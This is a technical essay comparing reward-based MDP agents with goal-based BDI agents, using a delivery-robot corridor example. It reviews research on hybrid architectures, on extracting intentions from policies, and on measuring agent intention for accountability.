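### Degrees of explicitness

How explicit a goal is depends on how much of it the program stores and what the program can do with it.

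| Language or system | What it stores about a goal | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpeak | an event, for as long as a plan for it is running | finding a plan |
| PRS | the same, with a record of which plans it has tried | trying another plan, and skipping a goal already achieved |
| CAN | success and failure conditions, separate from the plan | detecting success or failure whatever the plan is doing, and retrying |
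| CANPLAN2 | the same, with rules for when to adopt new goals | giving up a subgoal in favour of an alternative, and adopting goals unprompted |
| Jadex, as extended by Braubach and Pokahr | a separate item with its own life-cycle state | suspending and resuming a goal, weighing it against others, and keeping it without a plan |

Harland and colleagues add an estimate of how complete each goal is, which they implemented in CAN. One measure is the share of the expected resources that the agent has used, and another is how many of the intended effects it has brought about. They point out that the first measures effort rather than progress, since an agent can use a lot of battery without getting closer to its goal.

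An MDP can therefore describe its goal more explicitly than some BDI programs do. A stochastic shortest path problem is an MDP with a marked goal state, so a program can read from it where the robot should end up. An AgentSpeak program with the event `deliver` doesn't describe that state. But the shortest path planner can't suspend its goal or exchange it for another, because the goal is a fixed part of the problem.

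## What difference does an explicit goal make?

It hardly matters that a robot's goal is a fixed part of the problem if the robot delivers one parcel and then switches off, but it matters more once the robot has a second job. Suppose the robot also has to deliver a letter to cell 1, next to the stairwell, and starts in cell 2 as before. An MDP designer has to work out how to change the rewards so that the robot makes both deliveries, while a BDI programmer adds the letter delivery to the robot's list of goals.

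### Changing the goal during a run

Suppose the customer cancels the parcel when the robot has reached cell 3, and the office asks for the letter to go to cell 1 instead. The MDP policy still moves the robot right. The designer has to change the rewards and the transitions, because cell 1 should now be terminal and cell 4 should not, and the planner then has to solve the problem again. It can start from the old values, but here they are misleading because they rise towards cell 4, while the new ones fall (from 1 in cell 2 to 0.9 in cell 3). A five-cell problem is quick to solve again, but a large one may take as long as it did the first time.

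The BDI agent drops at(4), adopts at(1) and looks for a plan-rule. If its library contains

`achieve at(1) : at(3) ← left; left`

the robot turns round on its next move. If the library has no such rule, the agent adopts the new goal just as quickly but can't pursue it. The speed comes from work that the programmer did in advance. The MDP solver needs no new rule, because its transition probabilities already cover moves to the left.

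The designer of the MDP can also prepare for the change by making the current order part of the state. Five cells and two possible orders give ten states, and one policy covers them all. If the model includes the probability that customers change their minds, the planner can allow for it, perhaps by waiting in the middle of a long corridor. Gershman (2025) points out in *Subjective functions* that an agent that first chooses a goal and then pursues it is always equivalent to a single MDP with a larger state space. Keeping the choice of goal separate saves computation, because once the agent has fixed its goal, it can optimise its policy over far fewer states.

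### Holding two goals at once

Suppose the robot has to make both deliveries, each worth 1. The MDP needs a memory bit for each, which gives 20 states, and the task ends only when both bits are set or the robot falls. With γ = 0.9, delivering the letter first is worth 1 + 0.9³ ≈ 1.73 and delivering the parcel first is worth 0.9 + 0.9⁴ ≈ 1.56, so the planner chooses the letter first without needing a rule about the order. It can also take risk into account. If the robot had more than a 24% chance of falling down the stairs whenever it left cell 1, the best policy would be to deliver the letter last, because the robot would then never have to leave that cell.

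The BDI agent stores the two deliveries as separate goals with separate plans, `right; right` for the parcel and `left` for the letter. An interpreter that alternated between the plans would move the robot right, left and right, finishing both plans with the robot in cell 3 and nothing delivered. The agent therefore has to commit to one delivery and keep the other as an option. It chooses between them using a rule from the programmer, such as oldest first, which can easily give the worse order.

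Abel and Ho illustrate why combining good plans for separate goals doesn't necessarily produce a good plan for all of them. In one situation a rat wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and in another it wants the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the best routes for the two situations might take the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals before planning.

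### Is avoiding damp places a goal?

Rens and Moodley object to combining everything in one reward function. A planetary rover that has to collect gas may also do better to avoid damp places, where its parts could rust. If the designer penalises damp places, the planner will find routes around them. But they argue that nobody would call avoiding damp places the rover's task. They also object that the planner has to consider all its objectives at once and can't pursue one of them for a fixed period. They concede that a BDI agent has the opposite problem, because it must either switch between collecting gas and staying dry or build staying dry into every other goal.

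The line between preferences and goals is less clear than this example suggests. Unlike collecting gas, staying dry has no end, but neither does keeping a battery charged, which BDI programmers treat as a maintenance goal. Rens and Moodley's basic design has a separate function for preferences, while their extended design has only weighted goals and a cost for each action.

There is also a good argument for a single scale. Suppose the rover follows two separate rules. On a trip to collect gas, it detours six moves to avoid a damp patch, and on a trip to its charger, it drives through a damp patch to save two moves. If it instead drove through the patch on the gas trip and took the detour on the charger trip, it would still cross one damp patch but save four moves overall. A single reward function can't produce this waste, because the first choice implies that crossing a damp patch is at least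 as bad as six extra moves, and the second implies that it is no worse than two.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the general result. If an agent's preferences between uncertain outcomes meet four conditions, a single numerical scale exists on which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected value. One condition is that the agent can compare any two outcomes. Abel and Ho mention that the economist Robert Aumann and the philosopher Ruth Chang have criticized this assumption. A designer who can't say how many moves an injury is worth may well agree with them, and separate goals at least don't require that number. But the robot still has to act, and without a common scale its choices can be as wasteful as the rover's.

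### Sticking to a goal

An MDP policy contains no record of what the robot has started, but this doesn't have to make the robot erratic. Suppose it still has to deliver both the letter, worth 1, and the parcel, worth w.

| Robot's position | Parcel first | Letter first | Parcel first is better if w exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | 0.9w + 0.656 | 1 + 0.729w | 2.01 |
| Cell 3 | w + 0.729 | 0.9 + 0.656w | 0.50 |

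If w is 2.1, the robot leaves cell 2 for cell 4. If w drops to 1.5 when the robot reaches cell 3, and the planner solves the problem again, the robot still carries on with the parcel, although it would deliver the letter first if it were in cell 2. It has no stored intention and persists only because it is closer to cell 4 than before.

The MDP agent and a committed BDI agent act differently after a setback. If someone carries the robot back to cell 2, the MDP agent switches to the letter, for a total value of 2.09, while the BDI agent resumes the parcel delivery, for a total value of 2.01.

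People behave more like a BDI agent than an MDP agent. *Intention beyond Desire* reports four signs of commitment observed only in humans. People stuck with a plan despite setbacks, avoided paths that would tempt them to replan, settled on a plan gradually, and formed future plans before finishing the current one. Avoiding temptation would be pointless for a perfect planner, because an extra option can't lower the value of its best choice.

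Commitment is useful when deliberation takes a lot of computation. In the corridor, it loses about 4% of the value after that setback, which may be a smaller loss than the computation needed to solve the problem again. Commitment saves no computation for an agent with a complete and up-to-date policy, because that agent only looks up its next action. Gershman suggests that perseverance may help when many goals compete for attention, computing power is scarce or rewards are rare. But the agent may keep pursuing an unpromising goal.

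### Saying what the goal is

An observer can tell what the BDI robot is trying to do by finding at(4) among its goals. The MDP policy lists only "right" for cells 1, 2 and 3, which is compatible with several purposes. It is optimal for delivering the parcel, but also if the only reward is a penalty for entering the stairwell.

An observer therefore has to infer the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers it from a policy and a model of the world, as *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains. *Intentional policy graphs* instead uses an agent's behaviour to attribute desires and intentions to it, with a number for each. For one state of an agent that works with a human, the method's answer to "what?" is the desire "desire_to_service", with a value of 0.82. Its answer to "why?" is that the next action has a 0.99 probability of furthering that desire,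 by an expected 0.01. These answers are hypotheses about the agent, whereas a BDI agent's goal is part of the program that produces its behaviour.

But storing a goal doesn't guarantee that the agent's behaviour will match it, because a badly written plan can still take the robot down the stairs. If the solver works correctly, an MDP policy is at least the best one for the rewards in the model.

### The Tileworld comparison

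Simari and Parsons compared MDP and BDI agents in 2004 in the simplified Tileworld, where an agent scores by reaching holes before they vanish. Earlier studies had compared BDI agents only with each other, so nobody knew how far these agents fell short of the best possible performance. Simari and Parsons measured the share of holes an agent reached, varied how fast the holes appeared and vanished, and ran each setting 20 times.

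The BDI agent saw the whole grid, chose one hole and planned a route to it. In some runs it had to stand still for a number of steps while it planned. Since exact MDP solutions were out of reach for the grids they tested, Simari and Parsons used two kinds of approximation:

- **Nearest holes:** the planner ignores all but the nearest one, two or three holes. With three holes, this reduces a 7 × 7 grid from about 10¹⁶ states to about 960,000.
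- **Moving window:** four overlapping 4 × 4 grids, each solved exactly, cover a 7 × 7 area around the agent. Each grid suggests an action, and the agent takes the one with the highest expected value.

On the 7 × 7 grid, the best approximation, the one with three holes, outperformed the BDI agent even when the BDI agent could plan without delay. This is probably because value iteration looks beyond the next hole. If two holes are equally near and one is close to a group of others, that one is the better choice, but an agent that plans for a single hole has no reason to prefer it. Simari and Parsons also tried giving the planner information about how densely the holes were clustered, but this seemed to worsen its performance.

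On a 20 × 20 grid, the BDI agent overtook both the three-hole approximation and the moving window. It scored much higher when the holes changed slowly and at least as high when they changed faster, even though it had to pause to plan. The gap narrowed when the holes vanished too quickly for agents to reach them. Simari and Parsons show the scores as curves, without exact figures, and describe the work as preliminary.

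The large grid put the MDP agent at a serious disadvantage. With the moving window, it could see only three cells in each direction, while the BDI agent could see the whole grid. Tracking the three nearest holes over the whole grid would have required about 4.3 billion states. The result is therefore weak evidence about the difference between rewards and goals. It mainly shows how much computation is needed to find a policy for every state in advance, which the BDI agent avoided by planning one route from its current position.

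MDP planners can avoid that work too. An *online* planner searches a limited number of steps ahead from the current state, acts, and then searches again. Rens and Moodley plan this way, but they consider it impractical to look more than about seven steps ahead. Planners with learned models have since become much more capable. Richens and colleagues cite several agents that plan with an explicit model and perform impressively across many tasks. One of them, MuZero (2020), plays Go by searching ahead in a learned model. Go has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, compared with about 10¹²³ states in a 20 × 20 Tileworld. Such a planner would probably do much better on the large grid than the 2004 approximations. The BDI agent would still need less computation, because its planning time grows only linearly with the size of the world.

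### Agents that combine both designs

*A Belief-Desire-Intention Architecture with a Logic-Based Planner for Agents in Stochastic Domains* (Rens, 2010) distinguishes goal-driven agents, which act to reach a specific state, from utility-driven agents, which collect rewards spread over many states. The dissertation combines the two by putting a POMDP planner inside a BDI agent. *Hybrid POMDP-BDI* (Rens and Meyer, 2015) added desires that vary in intensity, and Rens and Moodley extended the design to let the agent pursue several intentions at once.

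In the extended design, each goal g has a weight W(g), which the designer sets, and a desire level D(g), which was zero at the start of the experiments. The satisfaction σ_g(B) is a number from 0 to 1 for how well the agent's belief state B meets the goal. Rens and Moodley propose this update rule:

$$D(g)\;\leftarrow\;D(g)+\big(1-i(g)\big)\,W(g)\,\big(1-\sigma_g(B)\big)$$

Here i(g) is 1 if the goal is currently an intention and 0 if it isn't. A waiting goal with weight 0.5 and satisfaction 0.4 therefore gains 0.3 at each update. Levels never fall, since only the differences between them matter. In an earlier version of the rule, the levels of current intentions also rose, and waiting goals sometimes never caught up.

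The goal with the highest level becomes an intention, unless the designer has marked it as incompatible with a current one. The agent can also drop an intention that has stalled, which in the experiments meant that the intention's satisfaction had risen by less than 0.05 per step on average over the last five steps. Unlike the commitment rules of Rao and Georgeff, this rule limits how long the agent persists without progress. Rens and Moodley give the example of an agent that wants a snack after a film but has its wallet stolen in the theatre. It gives up on the snack for now and heads home, while its desire for the snack keeps growing.

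The planner looks h steps ahead. It chooses the action a that maximises

$$Q(a,B,I,h)=\sum_{g\in I}W(g)\,\sigma_g(B)-\kappa(a,B)+\gamma\sum_{z}\Pr(z\mid a,B)\,\max_{a'}Q(a',B',I,h-1)$$

where I is the set of intentions, κ is the cost of the action, z is a possible observation and B′ is the belief state after it. This is an ordinary reward function, except that the sum includes only the goals that are currently intentions. When the intentions change, the planner uses the new sum in its next search. The agent therefore has a common scale for the goals it is pursuing and can still set other goals aside.

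Rens and Moodley tested the agent on a 6 × 6 grid with four corners to visit and 12 items to collect. Moves and turns failed 5% of the time. Each run lasted 100 actions, and the figures are averages over ten runs.

| Goals and weights | Visits to each target corner | Items collected |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting 1 | none targeted | 11 |
| Two corners 0.5 each | 4.1 and 4.2 | 0.3 |
| One corner 0.5, collecting 0.5 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
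| Four corners and collecting, 0.2 each | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.6 |

The weights clearly influence the agent's behavior, but the paper's conclusion that the agent pursues each goal in proportion to its weight is too strong. Halving the weight on collecting reduced the number of items collected by about two thirds, and with five equal weights the agent collected almost nothing.

In a second test, the agent had to keep a battery pack within a voltage range while charging the batteries. When the two goals had equal weight, the pack was in range 65.8% of the time if the agent could pursue both together and 53.6% if it had to alternate. With most of the weight on charging, alternating was slightly better, at 52% compared with 50%. Both tests show that the hybrid works, but neither compared it with a plain POMDP planner or a conventional BDI program, so they don't establish whether it is better than either.

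Rens and Moodley also describe AgentSpeak⁺, a lighter combination. The programmer writes ordinary BDI plans that call a POMDP planner wherever the best action is hard to specify in advance.

### The goal as an input

Reinforcement learning can also make the goal explicit by giving the policy a second input. A *goal-conditioned policy* π(s, g) takes a state and a goal and returns an action. In Gershman's version, the agent selects a goal g, and the reward is 1 in state g and 0 everywhere else. In the corridor, this policy would return "right" in cell 3 if the goal is to be in cell 4, and "left" if the goal is to be in cell 1. If training has covered both goals, the agent can switch between them without a new solution or a new plan-rule.

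Richens and colleagues allow more complicated goals that combine sequences and alternatives. In their example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

They also prove that this flexibility requires knowledge of the environment. Consider all goals with up to n successive subgoals, and suppose that the agent's probability of achieving each one is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. Its policy then determines every transition probability P to within

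$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.9, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.045. Richens and colleagues extract these probabilities by giving the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. Its choice shows which way is more likely to succeed. The proof assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other, so it doesn't cover an environment with a stairwell that the robot can't leave.

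A policy for one goal doesn't need transition probabilities. A robot that always goes right delivers its parcel, but its policy contains no information about what would happen if it went left. A BDI agent can also manage without transition probabilities as long as it has plans for only a few goals.

A goal-conditioned policy doesn't choose its goals, put them on hold or drop them, so another component has to supply g. Gershman proposes a higher-level decision process whose actions are goals. If this process simply maximised value, it would keep selecting the nearest achievable goal. Gershman therefore has it maximise the expected sum of future prediction errors, which works out as

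$$U_g(s)=V_g(s)-\hat V_g(s)$$

where V is the true value of pursuing the goal under the agent's policy and V̂ is the agent's current estimate. The agent is drawn to goals that turn out better than it expected. Once its estimate for a goal is accurate, U is zero and the agent moves on to another.

### Learned components in BDI agents

Recent work that adds machine learning to BDI agents rarely uses it to choose goals. Agiollo and Omicini surveyed 98 papers in October 2025 and sorted them by which part of the BDI cycle used a learned model. Of these, 81 used learning to represent beliefs, to plan, or both. Only three used it to filter desires into intentions, and none used it to generate the options from which an agent chooses. Half of the papers used large language models, mostly to store beliefs as text and to write plans.

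These counts depend on a broad definition of a BDI agent. Agiollo and Omicini included systems whose designers never mention beliefs or desires, if the parts mapped onto the BDI model. In many of those systems, goal selection may happen inside the language model, where a survey of components wouldn't find it.

Several of the systems represent desires and intentions only as vectors inside a neural network. This is efficient, but Agiollo and Omicini see it as a problem because nobody can then check what the agent intends, and allowing such checks is one of the main reasons for storing goals explicitly. They would like future systems to generate intentions in a symbolic form that a program can verify. They also found that only 25 of the 98 papers describe a learned model that keeps learning while the agent runs. In the other 73, the agent can revise its beliefs and goals when its environment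 changes, but the model that interprets them does not change.

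## Can intentions be read off a policy, and a policy built from intentions?

When an agent's intentions can't be looked up, it may be possible to infer them from its policy. Translating intentions into a policy would also be useful, because a programmer with good plans could use them to give an MDP solver a head start. Simari and Parsons proposed a method for each direction in 2006.

### Plans that obey a policy

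Simari and Parsons treat an intention as a state, so they use a separate term, *i-plan*, for a sequence of actions chosen to reach that state from a particular starting point. In the corridor, `right; right` is an i-plan for cell 4 from cell 2, and `right` is an i-plan for the same intention from cell 3.

Suppose an agent expects the actions ψ₁, …, ψ_p of an i-plan to take it from state s₀ through s₁, s₂ and so on to s_p. The i-plan *obeys* a policy π if

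$$\pi(s_{i-1})=\psi_i \quad\text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } p$$

The policy and the plan give the same action in every state along the expected route. A policy *conforms* to an i-plan if the two give the same action in every state that the actions actually lead to.

Some sensible plans don't match any policy. To deliver the letter to cell 1 and then the parcel to cell 4, the robot has to go left, right, right, right from cell 2. It goes left on its first visit to cell 2 and right on its second, but a policy has only one action for each state. Adding memory bits to the state solves this by making the two visits different states.

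Simari and Parsons compare a BDI agent with an MDP agent that has an optimal policy. In each of three propositions, they state that, under certain assumptions, all the BDI agent's i-plans obey that policy.

| Proposition | Environment | How the BDI agent must choose its intentions and i-plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent knows its state, and actions have fixed effects | It picks the ones with the highest reward |
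| 2 | The agent knows its state, but actions have uncertain effects | It picks the ones with the highest expected utility |
| 3 | The agent has only a probability distribution over states | As in Proposition 2, with these distributions as the states |

Both agents must also break ties in the same way, or they may take different routes of equal value.

The proofs are short because the result follows almost directly from the assumptions. If a BDI agent always picks the goal and the route that an optimal planner would pick, its plans will match the optimal policy. Simari and Parsons acknowledge that this is a demanding assumption for a BDI agent, which has to choose the best intention before it has worked out how much effort each one would take or how likely it is to succeed. They conclude that BDI agents aren't inherently suboptimal, but that in practice the agents' intentions come from a programmer's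 knowledge and not from an optimal policy.

The two agents also have to agree on what "best" means. Simari and Parsons suggest valuing an i-plan by dividing the reward for its i-th action by i:

$$V(\psi)=\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{R(s_{i-1},\psi_i)}{i}$$

Suppose the robot is in cell 2 and can make only one delivery, either the letter for a reward of 1 or the parcel for 1.5. Under this formula, the letter is worth 1 and the parcel is worth 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, so the BDI agent goes left. An MDP agent with γ = 0.9 values the letter at 1 and the parcel at 1.35, so it goes right. Simari and Parsons offer the formula as one of many possibilities, but Proposition 1 holds only for a formula that leads to the same plan as the MDP.

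Proposition 2 has a further problem, which the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose a revolving door lets the robot out to the left or right of the delivery point with equal probability. One more move in the correct direction delivers the parcel, and a move in the wrong direction loses it. The robot can also take a longer route that always needs three moves.

With γ = 0.9, a policy that uses the door and then turns the correct way is worth 0.9, and the longer route is worth 0.81. A fixed sequence such as "door, left" works only half the time, so it is worth 0.45. The best fixed sequence is therefore the longer route, although the optimal policy uses the door. Proposition 2 holds only if the BDI agent evaluates its first action assuming it can change its plan later. To do that correctly, it needs the values that an MDP solver computes.

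### Reading an intention off a policy

To extract an intention, Simari and Parsons follow the policy from the current state until they reach a local maximum. That state is the intention, and the actions leading to it are the i-plan. If actions have uncertain effects, they assume the most likely outcome of each, because the route would otherwise branch into a tree. They can continue from the intention to find the next one. The policy doesn't have to be optimal, but a suboptimal policy may not produce good plans.

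A policy only lists actions, so it has no local maximum of its own. The maximum has to be in the values of the states, which depend on the rewards. Yet Simari and Parsons leave rewards and desires out of their comparison, saying these can be "effectively ignored".

This leaves out how the encoding affects the intention, as the corridor shows. Going right is optimal in every cell under each of the encodings below (if the stairwell penalty is large enough in the step-cost case), but a search that starts in cell 2 and stops when the value is about to fall gives a different intention for each encoding. The paper does not include this check.

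| Encoding | Value of cell 2 | Value of cell 3 | Value of cell 4 | Intention found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-cost, no discounting | −2 | −1 | 0 | cell 4 |
| Goal-reward, γ = 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | cell 3 |
| Goal-reward with shaping, γ = 0.9 | −1.1 | −2 | 0 | cell 2 |

A terminal state has value zero, which can be lower than the value of the state before it. Simari and Parsons avoid this problem in their diagrams by giving the goal state the highest number. Their pseudocode also finds the goal state with a function that takes the whole MDP as an input, not just the policy. If the designer has marked the goal in the MDP, the procedure will find it by reading that label.

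Going right is also optimal if the only reward is a penalty for entering the stairwell. Every cell on the route then has value zero, so the values have no peak for the procedure to find. The procedure couldn't return "stay out of the stairwell" in any case, because it treats an intention as a state to reach.

In *Constructing BDI Plans from Optimal POMDP Policies*, published two years later, Pereira, Gonçalves and colleagues extended the approach to partially observable problems and generated working AgentSpeak rules. Their example is the Tiger Problem, in which an agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it. The reward is 10 for opening the safe door and −100 for opening the other. The agent can also listen, which has a reward of −1 and locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time.

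The optimal policy is a graph with five nodes, three for listening and one for opening each door. An agent that hears the tiger on the same side twice in a row opens the other door, and one that hears conflicting sounds returns to the start. Pereira and colleagues turn each node into one rule for its action and one rule for each possible observation.

The resulting program has explicit goals, but these goals, named `State(0)`, `State(1)` and so on, only specify which node comes next. No goal describes finding the reward or avoiding the tiger, so the program behaves optimally without containing a reason for its behaviour. If the penalty for meeting the tiger changed, a POMDP solver could compute a new policy, but the AgentSpeak program has no representation of the penalty to update.

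### Building a policy from plans

In the other direction, Simari and Parsons start with an i-plan of utility U(ψ) and give its i-th action the value

$$\text{val}(s_{i-1},\psi_i)=i\cdot U(\psi)$$

All other actions get zero. In each state on the route, the agent takes the action with the highest value. Value iteration then fills in the remaining states, so an agent that strays from the route can return to it. Simari and Parsons point out that the agent can use the policy before value iteration finishes, which could help in problems too large to solve exactly.

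Suppose the plan is to go right from cell 1 to cell 4, with a utility of 1. The three moves get the values 1, 2 and 3. Simari and Parsons use these values as the reward function, and according to Proposition 4, the resulting policy conforms to the plan.

A calculation for the corridor, which is not in the paper, shows that the policy can instead depart from the plan. Let cell 4 be terminal, let the robot move back at no cost, and let γ be 0.9. Following the plan earns

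$$1+0.9\times 2+0.81\times 3=5.23$$

The robot can instead go to cell 2 and then move back and forth between cells 2 and 3. It earns 2 on every second move, which gives

$$1+0.9\times\frac{2}{1-0.9^2}\approx 10.5$$

The optimal policy for these rewards therefore turns back at cell 3, so it doesn't conform to the plan and never delivers the parcel. The naive bonus for progress has the same fault. In this example, the optimal policy follows the plan only if γ is below about 0.72.

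If cell 4 isn't terminal, the optimal policy follows the plan to the end, then moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4 to collect the final reward of 3 repeatedly. The policy's value from cell 1 is about 15.6. It conforms to the plan in the technical sense, but a robot that keeps leaving the delivery point hardly serves the plan's purpose.

Proposition 4 still holds for a single plan if the numbers are action values, not rewards. In each state on the route, the plan's action is then the only one with a positive value, so the robot takes it. Value iteration must keep these values fixed and compute only the missing ones. For example, the plan `right; right` from cell 2 assigns 1 to the first move and 2 to the second. Moving right from cell 1 then gets a value of 0.9, so the policy also covers cell 1, where the original BDI program had no rule.

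Even on this reading, an agent with several plans can choose a less valuable one. Simari and Parsons process the plans one after another without restarting the count, so the first action of the second plan gets a higher multiplier than the last action of the first. Suppose the robot in cell 2 has the plan `right; right` for the parcel, worth 1, and the plan `left` for the letter, worth 0.5. If the algorithm takes the parcel first, its two moves get 1 and 2, and the letter's only move gets 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. In cell 2, left then has 1.5 and right has 1, so the robot chooses the letter.

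No policy could conform to both plans, because they need different actions in cell 2. The proof also assumes that each value is higher than the one before, but here the values are 1, 2 and 1.5. The proposition can therefore hold only for plans that need the same action in every state they share.

A designer could make a robot follow a single plan by giving a reward of -1 for any action that departs from it and zero for all other actions. But this would reward following the route rather than making the delivery, so the robot would receive no penalty for continuing to cell 4 after the customer had moved to cell 1.

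Simari and Parsons also note that BDI plans are usually less detailed than i-plans. A BDI plan may specify which rooms to pass through without fixing the robot's position in each. They suggest that such plans could tell an MDP solver which states to group together, leaving it with a small problem to solve inside each room. They had not yet tried this.

### Keeping intentions in the state

Simari and Parsons call a policy built from an agent's current plans a "snapshot". If the agent changes its intention, the policy may no longer be valid. They suggest working out what the BDI agent would decide in every state and recording its action there. This gives a complete policy without rewards, but they concede that it would take at least as much computation as solving the MDP directly.

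A policy that assigns one action to each state can describe an agent only if the agent's choice depends on the state alone. A committed agent's choice also depends on what it has already decided, so the state must include its current intention.

In *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues translate programs in the BDI language CAN into MDPs of this kind. Each state contains the agent's pending events, its beliefs and its partly executed intentions. The MDP's actions are mostly choices for the interpreter, such as which event to take up, which plan to select and which intention to advance. The probabilities come from physical actions that may fail.

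A *model checker*, a program that examines every possible run of a model, can then compute the lowest and highest probability of success over all the ways of making these choices, and return the choices that achieve the highest.

In one example, a robot has to wrap two products and move them to storage before they decay. Wrapping and moving each fail 30% of the time with a standard bag and 10% of the time with a premium bag. The robot has to start early enough to use a standard bag.

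| Requirement | Highest probability |
|---|---|
| Both products reach storage | 0.6561 |
| Both reach storage, at least one in a standard bag | 0.3969 |
| Both reach storage, both in standard bags | 0 |

The probability 0.6561 is 0.9⁴, since four actions have to succeed. The robot achieves it by wrapping the more urgent product first, then wrapping the other, and then moving them. The lowest probability is zero, because an interpreter that chooses badly misses the deadlines.

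The second example is a rover that must carry out experiments at two sites. All its moves succeed, yet its probability of completing the mission can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how the interpreter alternates between the two intentions. The rover may drive to the first site, switch to its other intention before doing the experiment, drive to the second site and switch back. CAN discards failed plans, so the rover can eventually run out of plans. The model checker found a strategy that guarantees success but includes unnecessary trips. Archibald and colleagues removed these trips by adding a reward structure that accounts for the distance travelled.

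This translation keeps more than the 2006 mapping does. The packing program gives each product a goal with a success condition and a failure condition, and the translated state still contains the intention for achieving that goal. However, the model checker can only choose among the plans in the program, so the best strategy it finds may be worse than the optimal policy for the same robot in the same environment.

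### Comparing an agent with the best and worst it could do

If an agent has no stored intentions, an observer can ask how much its policy contributes to a particular outcome. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) builds on later work by Simari and Parsons to develop a measure based on this idea, intended to help investigators decide whether a machine caused harm intentionally.

Let P_π(s) be the probability that an agent with policy π, starting in state s, ever reaches a given set of states. Let P_max(s) and P_min(s) be the highest and lowest probabilities that any comparable policy could achieve. The *agency* σ and the *intention quotient* ρ are then

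$$\sigma(s)=P_{\max}(s)-P_{\min}(s),\qquad \rho_\pi(s)=\frac{P_\pi(s)-P_{\min}(s)}{P_{\max}(s)-P_{\min}(s)}$$

If the probabilities are 0.9 at best, 0.1 at worst and 0.7 for the agent, its agency is 0.8 and its intention quotient is 0.75. Agency measures how much the agent's choices matter. If it is close to zero, even a quotient of 1 is weak evidence, because the outcome would have been about as likely whatever the agent did. Cano Córdoba therefore judges a whole sequence of events by averaging the quotients, weighted by agency.

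An agent counts as committed to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays high whenever the outcome is still possible and not yet practically certain. This definition is a numerical counterpart of Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal, with probabilities in place of the agent's beliefs.

Cano Córdoba tested the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. The sequence of events gave a quotient of 0.73 but an agency of only 0.18, so the evidence was too weak for a verdict. The method then generated similar scenarios by varying how slippery the road was, whether the truck was there and how cautious the pedestrian was. Adding 20 of these raised the quotient to 0.84 and the agency to 0.50, enough to count as evidence of intention.

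A comparison of three drivers used a threshold of 0.75 for intentional behaviour and 0.25 for unintentional behaviour.

| Driver | Intention quotient | Agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian when it can | 0.86 | 0.52 | intentional |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 0.53 | 0.64 | none after 100 scenarios |
| Drives cautiously | 0.14 | 0.50 | not intentional |

The scores match how Cano Córdoba designed the drivers. This is a useful check, but it doesn't show how the method would perform on a driver whose purpose nobody knew. The thresholds were arbitrary, and the scores also depend on which policies count as comparable. The test excluded cars that stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, since it would be unfair to compare a normal driver with one that barely moves.

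In the corridor, the measure assigns the robot too many intentions. A robot that always goes right from cell 2 is certain to reach cell 4 and could have avoided it, so its quotient for cell 4 is 1. Its quotient is also 1 for cell 3, which it merely passes through. Cano Córdoba proves that the quotient for avoiding a state is 1 minus the quotient for reaching it, so the robot also scores 1 for avoiding the stairwell. The measure doesn't show which of these the robot is aiming at, and it wouldn't distinguish the pain of a tooth filling from the filling.

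### Estimating intentions from observation

Cano Córdoba's method requires the agent's policy and a model of its environment, but the method in *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) requires only recordings of the agent's behaviour. An observer chooses a simplified description of the states, such as what a cooking agent is holding and whether the soup is ready. A program then counts how often each action and next state follow each state. From these counts it builds a *policy graph*, whose nodes are the states and whose links give the estimated probability of each action and next state.

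The observer also proposes desires. A desire d consists of a set of states S_d and an action a_d that would fulfil it there. To deliver soup, for example, the agent has to be holding soup in front of the serving counter and then perform the action "interact". The strength of the intention in state s is the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire:

$$I_d(s)=\sum_{p} P(p)\,P\big(a_d\mid \text{last state of } p\big)$$

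The sum covers all paths p from s to a state in S_d that don't fulfil the desire on the way. The 0.82 given earlier for "desire_to_service" is such a probability.

The observer attributes an intention to the agent only if I_d(s) reaches a chosen threshold. A higher threshold makes the attributions more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on pairs of agents that cook and serve onion soup in a video game, using 1,500 recorded episodes. In the best case, with a threshold of 0.5, they could attribute an intention to an agent 77% of the time, and the agent fulfilled it with a probability of 91%. For agents that specialised in serving in another kitchen, they could explain the behaviour only about 15% of the time.

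These figures depend on which desires the observer proposed. In one kitchen, two agents could reach neither the pots nor the serving counter, so none of the proposed desires applied to them. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest adding others, such as putting an onion on the shared counter for the partner. A low score may therefore mean that the observer proposed the wrong desires rather than that the agent has no purpose.

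The method also equates intending something with being likely to do it. In one run, it attributed no intention to an agent for about 80 steps. Both pots were full of soup, but the agent couldn't serve any because its partner hadn't passed it a plate. A BDI agent in the same position could still have the goal of serving soup.

The opposite error occurs when success is likely whatever the agent intends. An agent that chose its actions at random scored highly in a few rare states from which random actions usually fulfilled a desire. Cano Córdoba's measure guards against this by subtracting the lowest achievable probability of success, but that requires knowing what would happen if the agent acted differently, which recordings may not show.

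### Same behaviour, different reasons

Even a perfect record of an agent's behaviour can fail to show why it acted. Cano Córdoba describes a car whose camera confuses the numbers 30 and 80 on speed limit signs. The car accelerates to 80 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, which counts under the measure as evidence that it intends to break the limit. Inspecting its beliefs would show that it is trying to drive at the limit. Cano Córdoba argues that the measure is still useful for accountability, because other road users face the same systematic danger either way. But an engineer repairing the car needs to know whether to change its goal or its camera.

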